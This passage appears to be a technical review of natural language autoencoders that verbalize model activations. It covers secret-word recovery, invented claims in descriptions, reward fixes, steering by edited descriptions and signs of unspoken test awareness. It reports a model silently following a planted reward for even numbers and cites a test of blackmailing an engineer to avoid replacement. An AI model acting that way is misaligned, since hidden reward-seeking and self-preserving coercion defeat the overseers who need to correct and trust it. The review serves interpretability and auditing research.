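A taboo model's hidden word may also be unusually easy to read from its activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves strong traces in a model's activations, even on the first few tokens of random text, and that simple tools can identify the subject from these traces. A taboo model has one secret word that affects almost everything it writes, while a PersonaQA model has hundreds of facts, each relevant to one person. This could explain why verbalizers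 identify "moon" much more easily than the country of Mohammad Aziz. Karvonen and colleagues tried to make the traces fainter by using taboo models whose fine-tuning data was 90% ordinary chat.

### Describing the difference between two models

Another way to remove the influence of the text is to subtract it. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a fine-tuned model and its original on the same input and gave the verbalizer the difference between their activations at position $p$:

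$$\Delta_p = h_p^{\text{tuned}} - h_p^{\text{original}}$$

Whatever both models compute in the same way cancels out, including most of what they encode about the input, so what remains should mainly reflect the fine-tuning.

The researchers tested this on 20 taboo models for each of four open models, using neutral prompts. With four descriptions per vector, the verbalizers recovered the secret word for most of the taboo models. The word was easiest to recover before the user's message, where the text is only the chat template and a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, so no hint in the prompt could have contributed. But the difference at such a position is the same vector for every prompt, so each taboo model gives only one result there, no matter how many prompts the researchers use.

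Blasi Núñez and colleagues also counted how often the descriptions for each taboo model named the other models' secret words. Most secret words appeared mainly in the descriptions for their own model. But the verbalizers often named "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" for every model, so without this check "book" would have looked like one of the method's best results.

The same check helps to interpret a further experiment, in which the verbalizer was rewarded for naming the hidden word, trained on six words, and tested on seven others. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions naming the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while the rates for wrong words mostly stayed below 2%. So the verbalizer had become better at reading differences and wasn't just listing more nouns. For Gemma 3 12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

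They also compared methods on three Qwen models fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports. An agent used each method to work out what the fine-tuning had done. Its conclusions, graded from 1 to 5, averaged 2.67 with the NLA and 3.18 with an activation oracle. An agent that could only send the models up to five prompts averaged 1.80, so access to the internals revealed more than those prompts did. But the method of Minder and colleagues, which needs no trained verbalizer, had the best average, 3.55. This fits their point that the traces left by such fine-tuning are easy to read.

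### When the text contains the answer but the target can't report it

The tests described so far used fine-tuning to plant the information. Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that an ordinary model already has but doesn't report when asked. They chose three attributes that help a model predict text and that an assistant has probably not been trained to state: the age group of a blog's author, the period when a prose passage was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. They removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer.

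Bazzani and Mossing then put the question to Qwen3-8B in 32 wordings. Qwen answered each wording once from the document and once from NLA descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random positions. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording. They conclude that the descriptions bring out *latent knowledge*, meaning information the model has but can't or won't state.

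However, the information was in the text. Claude Opus 4.8, which read only the documents, did far better than Qwen did with the descriptions, so the result doesn't meet the strict definition of privileged information. At most, the descriptions reveal something people can't get by asking *Qwen*.

It is also unclear whether the knowledge was Qwen's. During its warm start, the verbalizer learned to imitate summaries that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from the text. Sonnet is a stronger model, and its summaries may well have included remarks that a passage sounded Victorian or that an essay read like a learner's English. The verbalizer could have learned from these summaries to recognise such cues, recovered some of the wording from the activation, and added an inference that Qwen never made. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the early rise in scores came during reconstruction training,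 when the verbalizer was no longer learning from Sonnet's summaries.

The comparison may also favour the descriptions simply because the verbalizer wrote eight at each position, giving Qwen dozens of attempts to characterise the document. One control could have Qwen write the same number of descriptions from the text and answer from those. Another could fine-tune a copy of Qwen to write Sonnet-style summaries from the text, without activations. If either control matched the verbalizer, the gain would come from describing the text before answering, or from training on Sonnet-style summaries. Without these controls, the comparison is evidence that the descriptions help Qwen answer, but not that they reveal information Qwen already had.

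### Controls for a convincing test

No single control rules out every other source of a correct answer. A convincing test would combine several:

1. *A baseline that reads the text.* It should use the same model as the verbalizer, with comparable training, and see the same stretch of text. The length matters for the verbalizer too. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning. It scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50, which was better than Qwen3-8B did with the full text.
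2. *The same text with different targets.* The description should change when the target's knowledge changes and the input doesn't.
3. *A verbalizer with conflicting knowledge.* Suppose the target has learned that Alice comes from Chile and the verbalizer has learned that she comes from Norway. "Chile" would be good evidence that the verbalizer read the activation, and "Norway" would show that it answered from memory.
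4. *Evidence that the activation holds the answer*, for example from a probe.
5. *The verbalizer's default answers.* Researchers should count how often it gives the same answer for targets where that answer is wrong.
6. *Direct questions to the target.* If ordinary prompting reveals the information, it isn't privileged.

Repeating the question is useful but can't replace these controls. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases where at least 8 of 10 samples agreed on the secret word, 19.4% of the cases remained, and the oracle was right in 94.3% of those, compared with 46.6% overall. But a verbalizer that outputs "book" for every model would also pass this filter, because its samples would always agree.

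Using a verbalizer from another model family would reduce the problem of shared weights. When Li and colleagues had Ministral read Llama's activations, the trained verbalizer's scores on the six sets of common facts fell to between 0 and 0.20, though they say inadequate training may be the cause. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains a separate adapter for each target so that one verbalizer can read several model families, and reports results competitive with verbalizers that read their own model. If two unrelated verbalizers give the same answer about a target, that answer is less likely to come from quirks they share with the target. They could still both answer "Pakistan" for Mohammad Aziz, because both have learned from similar text.

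The most convincing successes all involve information planted by fine-tuning, and they may not carry over to ordinary behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to predict whether changing a prompt would alter behaviour that a model had not been specially trained to show. The agent did no better with an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE than with the transcript alone. This is hard to predict, and the activations may not contain the answer.

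Li and colleagues suggest ways to test for privileged information without planting it. One is to use facts that only the target could have learned, because its training data is more recent than the verbalizer's. Another is to collect questions that the target and the verbalizer answer differently when given the same text, and check whether the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations.

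## Why descriptions contain false claims, and what reduces them

A verbalizer can name a hidden word correctly but add invented details. For the line about the carrot, the description from the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 included the upcoming rabbit but also an invented white jacket. The frequency of such inventions depends on the target model, the kind of claim and, to a large extent, how researchers count them.

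### Checking one claim at a time

Because most descriptions mix true and false statements, researchers have a language model split each description into single claims and compare each claim with the text that the target had read. Lek and colleagues asked their judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to give every claim one of four verdicts:

- *Supported*: the text states or implies it.
- *Contradicted*: the text is incompatible with it.
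- *Unsupported*: the text does neither.
- *Not assessed*: it predicts what comes next in the text or concerns the model's hidden computation.

The judge had to quote evidence for the first two verdicts. The *assertion risk* is the share of assessed claims that are contradicted or unsupported.

In one example, the text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description of the activation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell, all of which the text contradicts. But the description did convey that the text was revealing someone's real name, and the third name ends in "zell", as Grizzell does.

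Error rates from different projects are hard to compare because the choice of measure can change the result a great deal. Suppose a description has ten assessed claims, of which three are supported, two are contradicted and five are unsupported. Its assertion risk is 70%. A measure that counted only contradictions would give 20%, or $2/5 = 40\%$ if it also left the unsupported claims out of the total.

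All these measures check descriptions against the input text, which causes two problems. If a taboo model's hidden word is "moon" and a description says the text is about the moon, the judge will count an error, even though the description reveals the word an auditor is looking for. The judge also can't assess a statement such as "the model suspects a test". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their results on confabulation apply only to claims about the input. As Šekrst and Geld point out, Anthropic concedes in its announcement that the same problem could extend to claims about internal reasoning, which are harder to verify. The error rate for claims about the text is at best an indirect guide to the error rate for claims about internal reasoning.

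### Themes, names and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary web-like text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract and judge the claims in the descriptions. The text supported 64% of claims about its themes, 28% of claims about named entities, and 24% of claims about specific details, such as quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text. Haiku sometimes put claims in the wrong category, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap between themes and the other two categories.

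They also looked for signs that could help a reader tell true claims from false ones. For each text, they described the activations at each of the last ten tokens and counted how often each claim in the final token's description also appeared in the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. In another test, they deleted claims one at a time and measured the effect on the reconstruction. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. These patterns hold on average, but the effect of deleting a claim varied so much between transcripts that the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

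A small experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* suggests that the reconstructor is much better at matching descriptions to activations than at detecting whether a particular claim is true. The experiment used the reconstructor to judge which of several accounts best fitted an activation. The verbalizer's own description beat accounts of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against a copy of itself with one claim made false, it won only 60.2% of the time over 35 cases, where chance is 50% and the standard error is 6.7 points. This second result is hard to interpret precisely because the original description may already have contained false claims, but it fits the result from the deletions.

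### Whether training makes descriptions less accurate

The NLAs that Anthropic released for open models make many false claims. Lek and colleagues measured an assertion risk of 76% for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, 83% for Gemma 3 12B, and 93% for Qwen2.5-7B. Unsupported and contradicted claims took up more than half of the text for all four models. The descriptions were still informative, since a judge given only a description could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

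Lek and colleagues then retrained NLAs for three open models and followed the descriptions during training. They combined the assertion risk $R$ and the number of writing defects $D$ into an index relative to the start of reinforcement learning:

$$I(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\frac{R(t)}{R(0)} + \frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right]$$

The index rose with the fraction of variance explained (FVE), with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 for the three models. The index averages the relative changes in assertion risk and in writing defects, so it can rise mostly because the writing gets worse. For example, if the assertion risk went from 70% to 77% and the defects from 0.6 to 1.5 per description, the index would be $(1.1 + 2.5)/2 = 1.8$, and most of the rise would come from the defects. The share of unsupported material itself rose by up to 11 percentage points. Two quantities that both increase during training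 will correlate strongly whether or not one causes the other.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. They also saw the writing get steadily worse, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. This does not explain why the rate of false claims rose in one case and not in the other. One obvious difference is that the Claude target models are far more capable than the open ones, which had 7 to 12 billion parameters, and a verbalizer inherits the abilities of its target. The NLA for Opus 4.6 also reached an FVE of only 0.61, compared with about 0.75 for the retrained open ones, so optimisation may not have gone as far.

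The overall error rate could also rise because descriptions make a different mix of claims. By Anthropic's figures, 44% of claims would be supported if half were about themes and half about details. If only a quarter were about themes, 34% would be supported, even though neither kind had become less reliable. Descriptions did become more specific during training in Lek and colleagues' experiments, so a change in the mix may be part of the explanation. Reporting error rates separately for themes, entities and details throughout training would show how much it contributes.

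### What the verbalizer inherits from its teacher

During its warm start, the verbalizer learns to imitate another model's guesses about what a language model might represent. Researchers deliberately altered these guesses for an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B to find out how much of the guesswork remains after the later training.

In the mildest version, every guess ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add it to every description, and reinforcement learning removed it in fewer than 100 of 780 steps. The researchers then had Claude weave a love of Carthage into its guesses, so that it would be harder to separate from the rest. Carthage still appeared in 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and in 0.6% after 200. Reinforcement learning probably removed these mentions because descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and words about Carthage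 used up space without helping to identify the activation.

In the most revealing version, Claude had to write guesses that were related to the text but false. The researchers compared the resulting NLA with a normal one. They had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the descriptions of 1,000 new texts, and called a claim plausible if it was true of the text:

| | Normal guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
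| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA almost caught up with the normal NLA in reconstruction, but more than 99% of its claims remained implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA's claims less plausible, as Lek and colleagues found for the same target model. The experiment used one small model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents, and the normal NLA was already far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. Larger systems may therefore behave differently.

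Training may not remove a teacher's bias if the bias helps the reconstructor. In the Carthage versions, the praise of Carthage didn't help because it had nothing to do with the text. Suppose instead that the teacher described every courtroom scene as a quarrel over money. The reconstructor could use that phrase to identify a courtroom scene, so training would tend to preserve it even if it were false.

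The researchers offer two hypotheses for how an NLA can reconstruct well from false descriptions. The first is that a few true words may supply most of the information the reconstructor uses. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. For example, when it described an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it invented an origin in Portuguese fishing villages but still reported that the passage ended in "wheat". The second hypothesis is that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way, and the reconstructor learns the pattern.

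There is good evidence for the first. *some observations about nla explanations* reports that the Gemma 3 12B NLA's descriptions nearly always have three parts, which cover the document type, the surrounding words and the final token. Removing the part about the final token raised the reconstruction error much more than removing the other two together. The researchers who altered the warm start also trained an NLA using only the last paragraph of Claude's guesses, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. A description could apparently be wrong about everything except the last few words of the text and still score well.

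### Why false details go unpunished

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested directly whether reconstruction depends on the truth of single claims. For each claim $c$ in a description $z$, the method changes that claim alone to a false alternative and measures the drop in a reconstruction score $r$, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

$$\Delta r(c) = r(z) - r(z_{\neg c})$$

Of 1,517 specific claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, only 2.1% produced a drop of more than 0.05. For nearly all the others, training would have barely favored one version of the claim over the other. The true share is probably higher, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control, a related procedure recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

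The activation may also lack the details. Dingeto found that a linear probe recovered specific facts about a third as well as it recovered the general topic. This suggests how an invented detail can arise:

1. The activation encodes the general subject, such as an awards ceremony, but not who hosted it.
2. The warm start has taught the verbalizer a style full of names and quotations.
3. The verbalizer fills in a likely name.
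4. The reconstruction is about equally good with the wrong name, so training doesn't correct it.

*fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* reports that about 90% of the specific claims made by an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B had no support in the text. These false details evidently still contributed to the FVE. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in a description with others of the same type lowered the FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by only 0.072.

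The difference probably depends on whether one claim is changed or all of them. A description often repeats the same information in several places, so the rest of the text can make up for one altered claim. Swapping every quotation at once also removes the final words of the input, which are very important for reconstruction. A wrong name can still carry some information, since "James" in place of "Mike" indicates an English-speaking man, much as "Sarah" and "marbles" could stand for Alice and her apples.

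Dingeto also found false phrases that worked as a private code between the model that wrote the descriptions and the reconstructor. The experiments used small models and artificial stories, so the true content of every activation was known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction depended on some false phrases. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, the share of these phrases on which the reconstruction depended fell from between 0.53 and 0.89 to between 0.08 and 0.23, but the reconstruction still depended on the true claims. The original pair had therefore learned meanings for the false phrases that the new reconstructor did not share. The same swap would be a good way to test the hypothesis about regular patterns in false claims on full-sized NLAs.

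### Rewarding more than one reconstructed point

When an activation was equally likely to point up, down, left or right, the true description "horizontal" received no reward, because the standard reward depends on a single reconstructed point and no single point can represent "either left or right".

Lek and colleagues designed *Flow-NLA* to reward such information. Its reconstructor receives the description together with a noisy copy of the activation, and has to work out what noise was added. If the activation is $x$ and the noise is $\epsilon$, the noisy copy is

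$$x_\lambda = a_\lambda x + b_\lambda \epsilon , \qquad a_\lambda^2 + b_\lambda^2 = 1,$$

where $\lambda = \ln(a_\lambda^2/b_\lambda^2)$ is high when the copy is mostly signal and low when it is mostly noise. The verbalizer's reward for a description $z$ of an activation $h$ is

$$R(h, z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\,\big\|\epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}(x_\lambda, \lambda, z)\big\|_2^2\, d\lambda ,$$

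where $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise. The reward is higher when the description helps to remove noise, whatever the noise level.

Now suppose the true activation points right, at $(1, 0)$, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each entry has moved it to $(0.55, 0.5)$ after rescaling. This point is almost as close to "up", at $(0, 1)$, as it is to "right". Without a description, the probabilities are about 0.51 for right, 0.44 for up and 0.05 for the other two combined. The best estimate is the average of the four directions weighted by these probabilities, about $(0.48, 0.41)$, and its squared error is $0.52^2 + 0.41^2 \approx 0.44$. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, which raises the probability of right to about 0.955. The best estimate becomes $(0.91, 0)$, with a squared error of about 0.008. The gain from the description, averaged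 over the possible noise and added up over all noise levels, is about $\ln 2$, which corresponds to halving the number of possibilities.

On three open models, Flow-NLA had fewer unsupported claims and fewer writing defects than the standard method, at about the same accuracy on 12 questions about the text:

| Target model | Assertion risk, standard | Assertion risk, Flow-NLA | Writing defects, standard | Writing defects, Flow-NLA | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, Flow-NLA |
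|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Descriptions from Flow-NLA were slightly worse for predicting whether the Qwen and Apertus models would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, but slightly better for Gemma. The method is also harder to train. An earlier version of the reward was abandoned because the reconstructor's samples became too similar. The final version scores descriptions with a running average of the reconstructor's weights to keep the reward steady.

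These are useful gains, but well over half of the claims still lack support. Flow-NLA mainly prevents the increase in unsupported claims that normally occurs during training. The four-direction example explains why a standard NLA may leave out true information, but it doesn't by itself explain why a better reward should reduce false claims. Lek and colleagues say that their reward can still favour unsupported wording. Perhaps true distinctions that the reward now credits take up space that invented claims would otherwise fill, but the experiments don't test this.

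### Rewarding claims for being true

A more direct remedy is to pay the verbalizer for accuracy. Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLAs for 500 steps in the usual way and then for 50 more with an extra reward. Claude Opus 4.8 read the source text and four sampled continuations, and gave each description a score $s$ from 1 to 9 for the accuracy of its claims. The extra reward was

$$0.0213 \times \frac{s - 5}{4},$$

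so a perfect description gained 0.0213 and the worst lost the same amount. The number looks tiny, but reconstruction errors for the same activation differ so little that the extra term accounted for about half of the variation in reward. Specific, correct claims earned the most, and claims that Opus couldn't check neither gained nor lost anything.

The short phase substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the text. Performance clearly fell in only one test, where the researchers steered the target by adding a concept to its activations and the verbalizer became less likely to mention that concept. A plausible reason is that a steered concept is in the activation but not in the text, so training with a judge that reads only the text discourages the verbalizer from mentioning it. Performance on the secret words of taboo models did not fall noticeably, so the damage seems limited,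 but an auditor should be concerned about any training that discourages reports of things missing from the transcript.

Penalising false claims from the beginning worked badly because it reduced them mainly by making the descriptions vague. For example, one source text was a Korean language programme's announcement of an event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The standard NLA's description placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola University Chicago. With supervision throughout, the description was of an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is true but much less informative. If a correct detail earned 1 point, a false one lost 1 point, and details were right 24% of the time, each detail would lose an average of $0.76 - 0.24 = 0.52$ points, so descriptions would score better with no specific details. By contrast, the short final phase raised Opus's vagueness rating only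 from 3.2 to 3.6.

Another version takes less compute because it needs no judge. *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* adds to the reward the share of names and numbers in a description that also occur in the source text. If the description mentions Jake and the number 17, and only Jake is in the text, the score is 0.5. Over 800 further training steps, the average score on new texts rose from 0.124 to 0.417, and the FVE went from 0.413 to 0.419, so accuracy and reconstruction evidently don't have to conflict. However, false or empty descriptions can also score well. "Bob lent Alice a book" would get full marks for a text in which Alice lent Bob the book, and so would a verbalizer that copied out names without saying anything about them. The result comes from a single model.

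Dingeto used two training methods to reward the verbalizer for claims on which the reconstruction depended. The scores improved, but a separate check of individual claims found no change. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which altered the pieces that the reward counted.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) drop the activation reconstructor. They first train a model to reproduce the source text from one activation. The model then writes several versions of each text, and they train it to prefer versions with higher combined scores for gist, details, and correct names and numbers. A separate model answers questions using only the recovered text, so a reader can inspect that text to see where a wrong answer came from. For Llama 3.1 8B, four rounds of this training raised the gist score from 0.42 to 0.59 and the detail score from 0.50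 to 0.62. On clinical summaries, the method invented patient names far less often than verbalizers trained to answer questions.

However, the method also made outputs more repetitive. The share of outputs in which at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats rose from 0.6% to 28%, and it reached 56% for Mistral Small 24B. Because the method is designed for text inversion, it can make a verbalizer more accurate about what the target read, but it does not train the verbalizer to report anything that the target inferred or was hiding.

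### Giving the verbalizer more to read

If descriptions contain invented claims partly because the activation lacks information, more input might help. Bazzani and Mossing found that their standard NLA, trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, named six of the taboo words more reliably when they gave it activations from an earlier layer. They therefore trained a version that receives activations from 28 layers at the same position but still reconstructs only layer 24. It was better at finding the taboo words and the steered concepts, and about as good or better on the other tests. The improvement on steered concepts is unsurprising, since they had added those concepts at layer 12. A further version also received a weighted summary of earlier positions, which mainly helped it identify the period when a passage was written.

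These changes reduce omissions more than false claims. The gain in factual accuracy that Bazzani and Mossing highlight came from the final reward phase. With more input, a verbalizer can describe more without guessing, but a reward based on reconstruction alone still does little to discourage claims that the input doesn't support.

Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead. During its training, small linear classifiers learn to predict chosen content from its activations, and the target learns to keep that content readable. In the artificial stories, a newly trained verbalizer then stated the chosen content correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, the verbalizer was correct only 44 to 46% of the time, although a probe could read the content reliably. In the control, it was almost never correct. The training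 reduced the model's ability to predict text only slightly. But a developer has to choose the content in advance and alter the model, so the method can't uncover problems nobody thought of, and an outside auditor can't use it.

### Reading for recurring themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading NLA descriptions for their themes rather than for individual claims, and giving more weight to a claim that appears at several tokens. This requires no extra training and follows from their error rates. Where a claim appears can also be informative. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 gave 491 as the answer to a sum although a rigged tool had returned 492. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it was registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive.

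When a claim recurs across descriptions of neighbouring activations, each repetition adds less evidence than an independent description would, because the activations share much of their content and the same verbalizer describes them all. If the verbalizer misreads one activation, it may well misread the next in the same way.

Looking for what recurs across tokens suits a state that lasts for many tokens, but it can miss important information that is present for only a few. Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over windows of different lengths before describing them, which keeps what neighbouring activations share and dilutes the rest. On taboo models, longer windows gave steadily worse results because the secret word is easiest to find at the start of the assistant's reply. In another test, Qwen invented a fact after a tool failed, and the descriptions revealed the invention more often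 as the window grew, until the window was longer than the invented passage.

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor who samples a few positions may have no neighbouring descriptions to compare. Bazzani and Mossing also tried training on averaged activations, which makes wide windows more usable and reduces the number of descriptions needed.

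### When to stop training

More training does not fix false claims, and it can remove useful claims. In Bazzani and Mossing's training curves, scores for naming a maths method and for dating prose fell after the early steps, while scores for secret words kept rising and scores for steered concepts rose for most of the training. They suggest that where scores are still rising, the verbalizer has not yet learned to report everything it is rewarded for reporting.

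Like the score for hints, the score for estimating a blogger's age stayed flat after the first 100 steps, perhaps because the activations hold little information about age. This explanation has some support, because even Claude Opus 4.8, reading the full text, was much worse at guessing a blogger's age than at dating prose or identifying a writer's native language.

The best checkpoint therefore depends on what an auditor is looking for, and the FVE can't be used to choose it, because reconstruction improves throughout training. Bazzani and Mossing recommend testing NLAs on a wide range of tasks. Measuring claim accuracy at the same checkpoints and keeping some of the earlier ones would make sense, since an NLA trained for longer may be better at finding a hidden word but less accurate in almost everything it says about the text.

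## Testing a description by intervening on the model and predicting its behaviour

Comparing a description with the input text can't show whether a claim about what the model is doing is true. In the couplet about the carrot, for example, neither the first line nor the model's second line could show whether Claude Opus 4.6 had planned the word "rabbit".

A causal test changes the activation and checks whether the output changes in the way the description predicts. Šekrst and Geld use as their standard an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers suppressed a feature they had labelled "Texas" and put in one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the label had been wrong, the swap would probably not have produced this answer. Comparing the label with the prompt could not have shown that the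 label was right, because the prompt mentions Dallas whether or not the model uses Texas as an intermediate step.

### Editing a description to change a rhyme

With an NLA, such a test is easy to set up, because the reconstructor can turn any text into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of the line break after "grab it" and rewrote everything connected with the rabbit rhyme. "Rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They then rebuilt an activation from the original description $z$ and another from the edited description $z'$, subtracted one from the other, and added the difference to the model's own activation $h$ at the line break:

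$$\Delta = R(z') - R(z), \qquad h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

Here $R$ is the reconstructor and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. Subtracting cancels whatever the two rebuilt activations have in common, so $\Delta$ should contain mainly the change from rabbit to mouse. As a two-dimensional example, suppose the rebuilt activations are $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, so their difference is $(-0.2, 0.2)$. If $h$ is $(10, 0)$ and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the formula scales the difference to a length of 5, giving about $(-3.5, 3.5)$, and the model continues from about $(6.5, 3.5)$.

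With the edit, the model wrote second lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". At steering strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or be poorly reconstructed.

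Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. In Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. This supports the idea that the layer was part of the problem, although the two models may also differ in other ways.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the experiment. The edited description contains the word "mouse", so the added vector may just make "mouse" more likely in any text. The disappearance of "rabbit" doesn't rule this out, because making one word much more likely makes others less likely. Adding the same vector at the end of an unrelated line of verse would help show how much of the effect depends on the plan.

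### Turning a reward into a penalty

A second experiment avoids this problem because the edit doesn't mention the output it should produce. The system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the code, but with it almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions mentioned the reward and indicated that the model suspected an alignment test.

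Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions at the last character of the code, changing "reward" to "penalty". They averaged the difference vectors from five descriptions and added the result at that position. They repeated this ten times with new descriptions. Odd answers were much more common than when they added a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

This result is stronger evidence than the rhyme. If the vector only promoted the words of the edited description, there would be no obvious reason for the model to produce odd numbers. The model's later layers have to use the altered information to get from "even numbers are penalised" to an odd answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captures what the model believes about its situation before it chooses a number.

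Šekrst and Geld interpret the result more cautiously. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond to it much as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show that the state affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. That seems the safer conclusion. The behaviour was also fragile, as the rate of even answers varied with the size of the reward and the researchers couldn't reproduce the experiment on Anthropic's public interface.

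Edited descriptions can also steer longer pieces of reasoning. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) identified 35 points in one maths solution by the small model Qwen3-1.7B where the text was about to turn to doubt, with a word such as "Wait". At each point, Vitenko replaced the description's prediction of doubt with a prediction that the solution would continue. Adding the average of the 35 difference vectors at paragraph breaks while the model worked on other problems shortened its output by 45.8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. Accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points on GSM8K and by 3 to 7 points on competition problems.

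This is a useful method of steering, but it gives only limited support to the descriptions. Vitenko did not test whether handwritten sentences that were not derived from any activation would have worked as well. The opposite edit, which rewrote the descriptions to predict doubt, produced a vector that did not make the model express more doubt, although reversing the successful vector did. The wording of an edit therefore does not reliably predict its effect, and successful edits are more convincing when researchers also report the ones that failed.

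### Checking descriptions of unspoken evaluation awareness

Nobody can observe whether a model privately suspects a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken that suspicion and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. For each transcript, they described the activations at 50 random tokens of Opus 4.6's responses. A language model graded each description, and the transcript counted as "aware" if at least one referred to a test or benchmark. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. A separate grader checked whether the model had written that it was being tested.

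| What the researchers changed | Expected effect on measured awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The source of the transcripts: 16 evaluations or ordinary use | Higher on the evaluations | Above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, compared with 4% on coding sessions from ordinary use |
| The model's activations, steered towards or away from awareness | Higher or lower, depending on the direction | As expected on all six evaluations |
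| The prompts of 11 evaluations, rewritten to be more realistic | Lower | Equal or lower on all 11, but several differences were within the noise |

The 4% for ordinary use is 2 of 50 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and in both the user was discussing how to design evaluations. In seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, the model never wrote that it was being tested. The researchers steered the model using the difference between its activations on a prompt that said it was being tested and on a matched control prompt. To make a prompt more realistic, they might turn a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who needs help with a result from their own lab.

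Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the measure is not calibrated, so a figure of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. Counting a transcript as aware if just one of its 50 descriptions is flagged is an arbitrary rule, and it strongly affects the result. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and its errors were independent, about $1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 5\%$ of transcripts would wrongly count as aware. At one error in 100, this would rise to 39%.

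The measure can also be too low. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the model's written output mentioned the possibility of a test more often than the descriptions did. Even descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement did not mention this possibility. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

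### Identifying a state without saying what it does

Even as a comparison, the measure may not track what it is named for. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in the model differs between evaluations and ordinary use, but argue that none of the three manipulations shows that this state is a belief about being tested. It could encode how artificial the prompt looks, or the formatting typical of benchmarks. Making a prompt more realistic would weaken any of these, and any other feature that differs between the conditions would pass the same tests.

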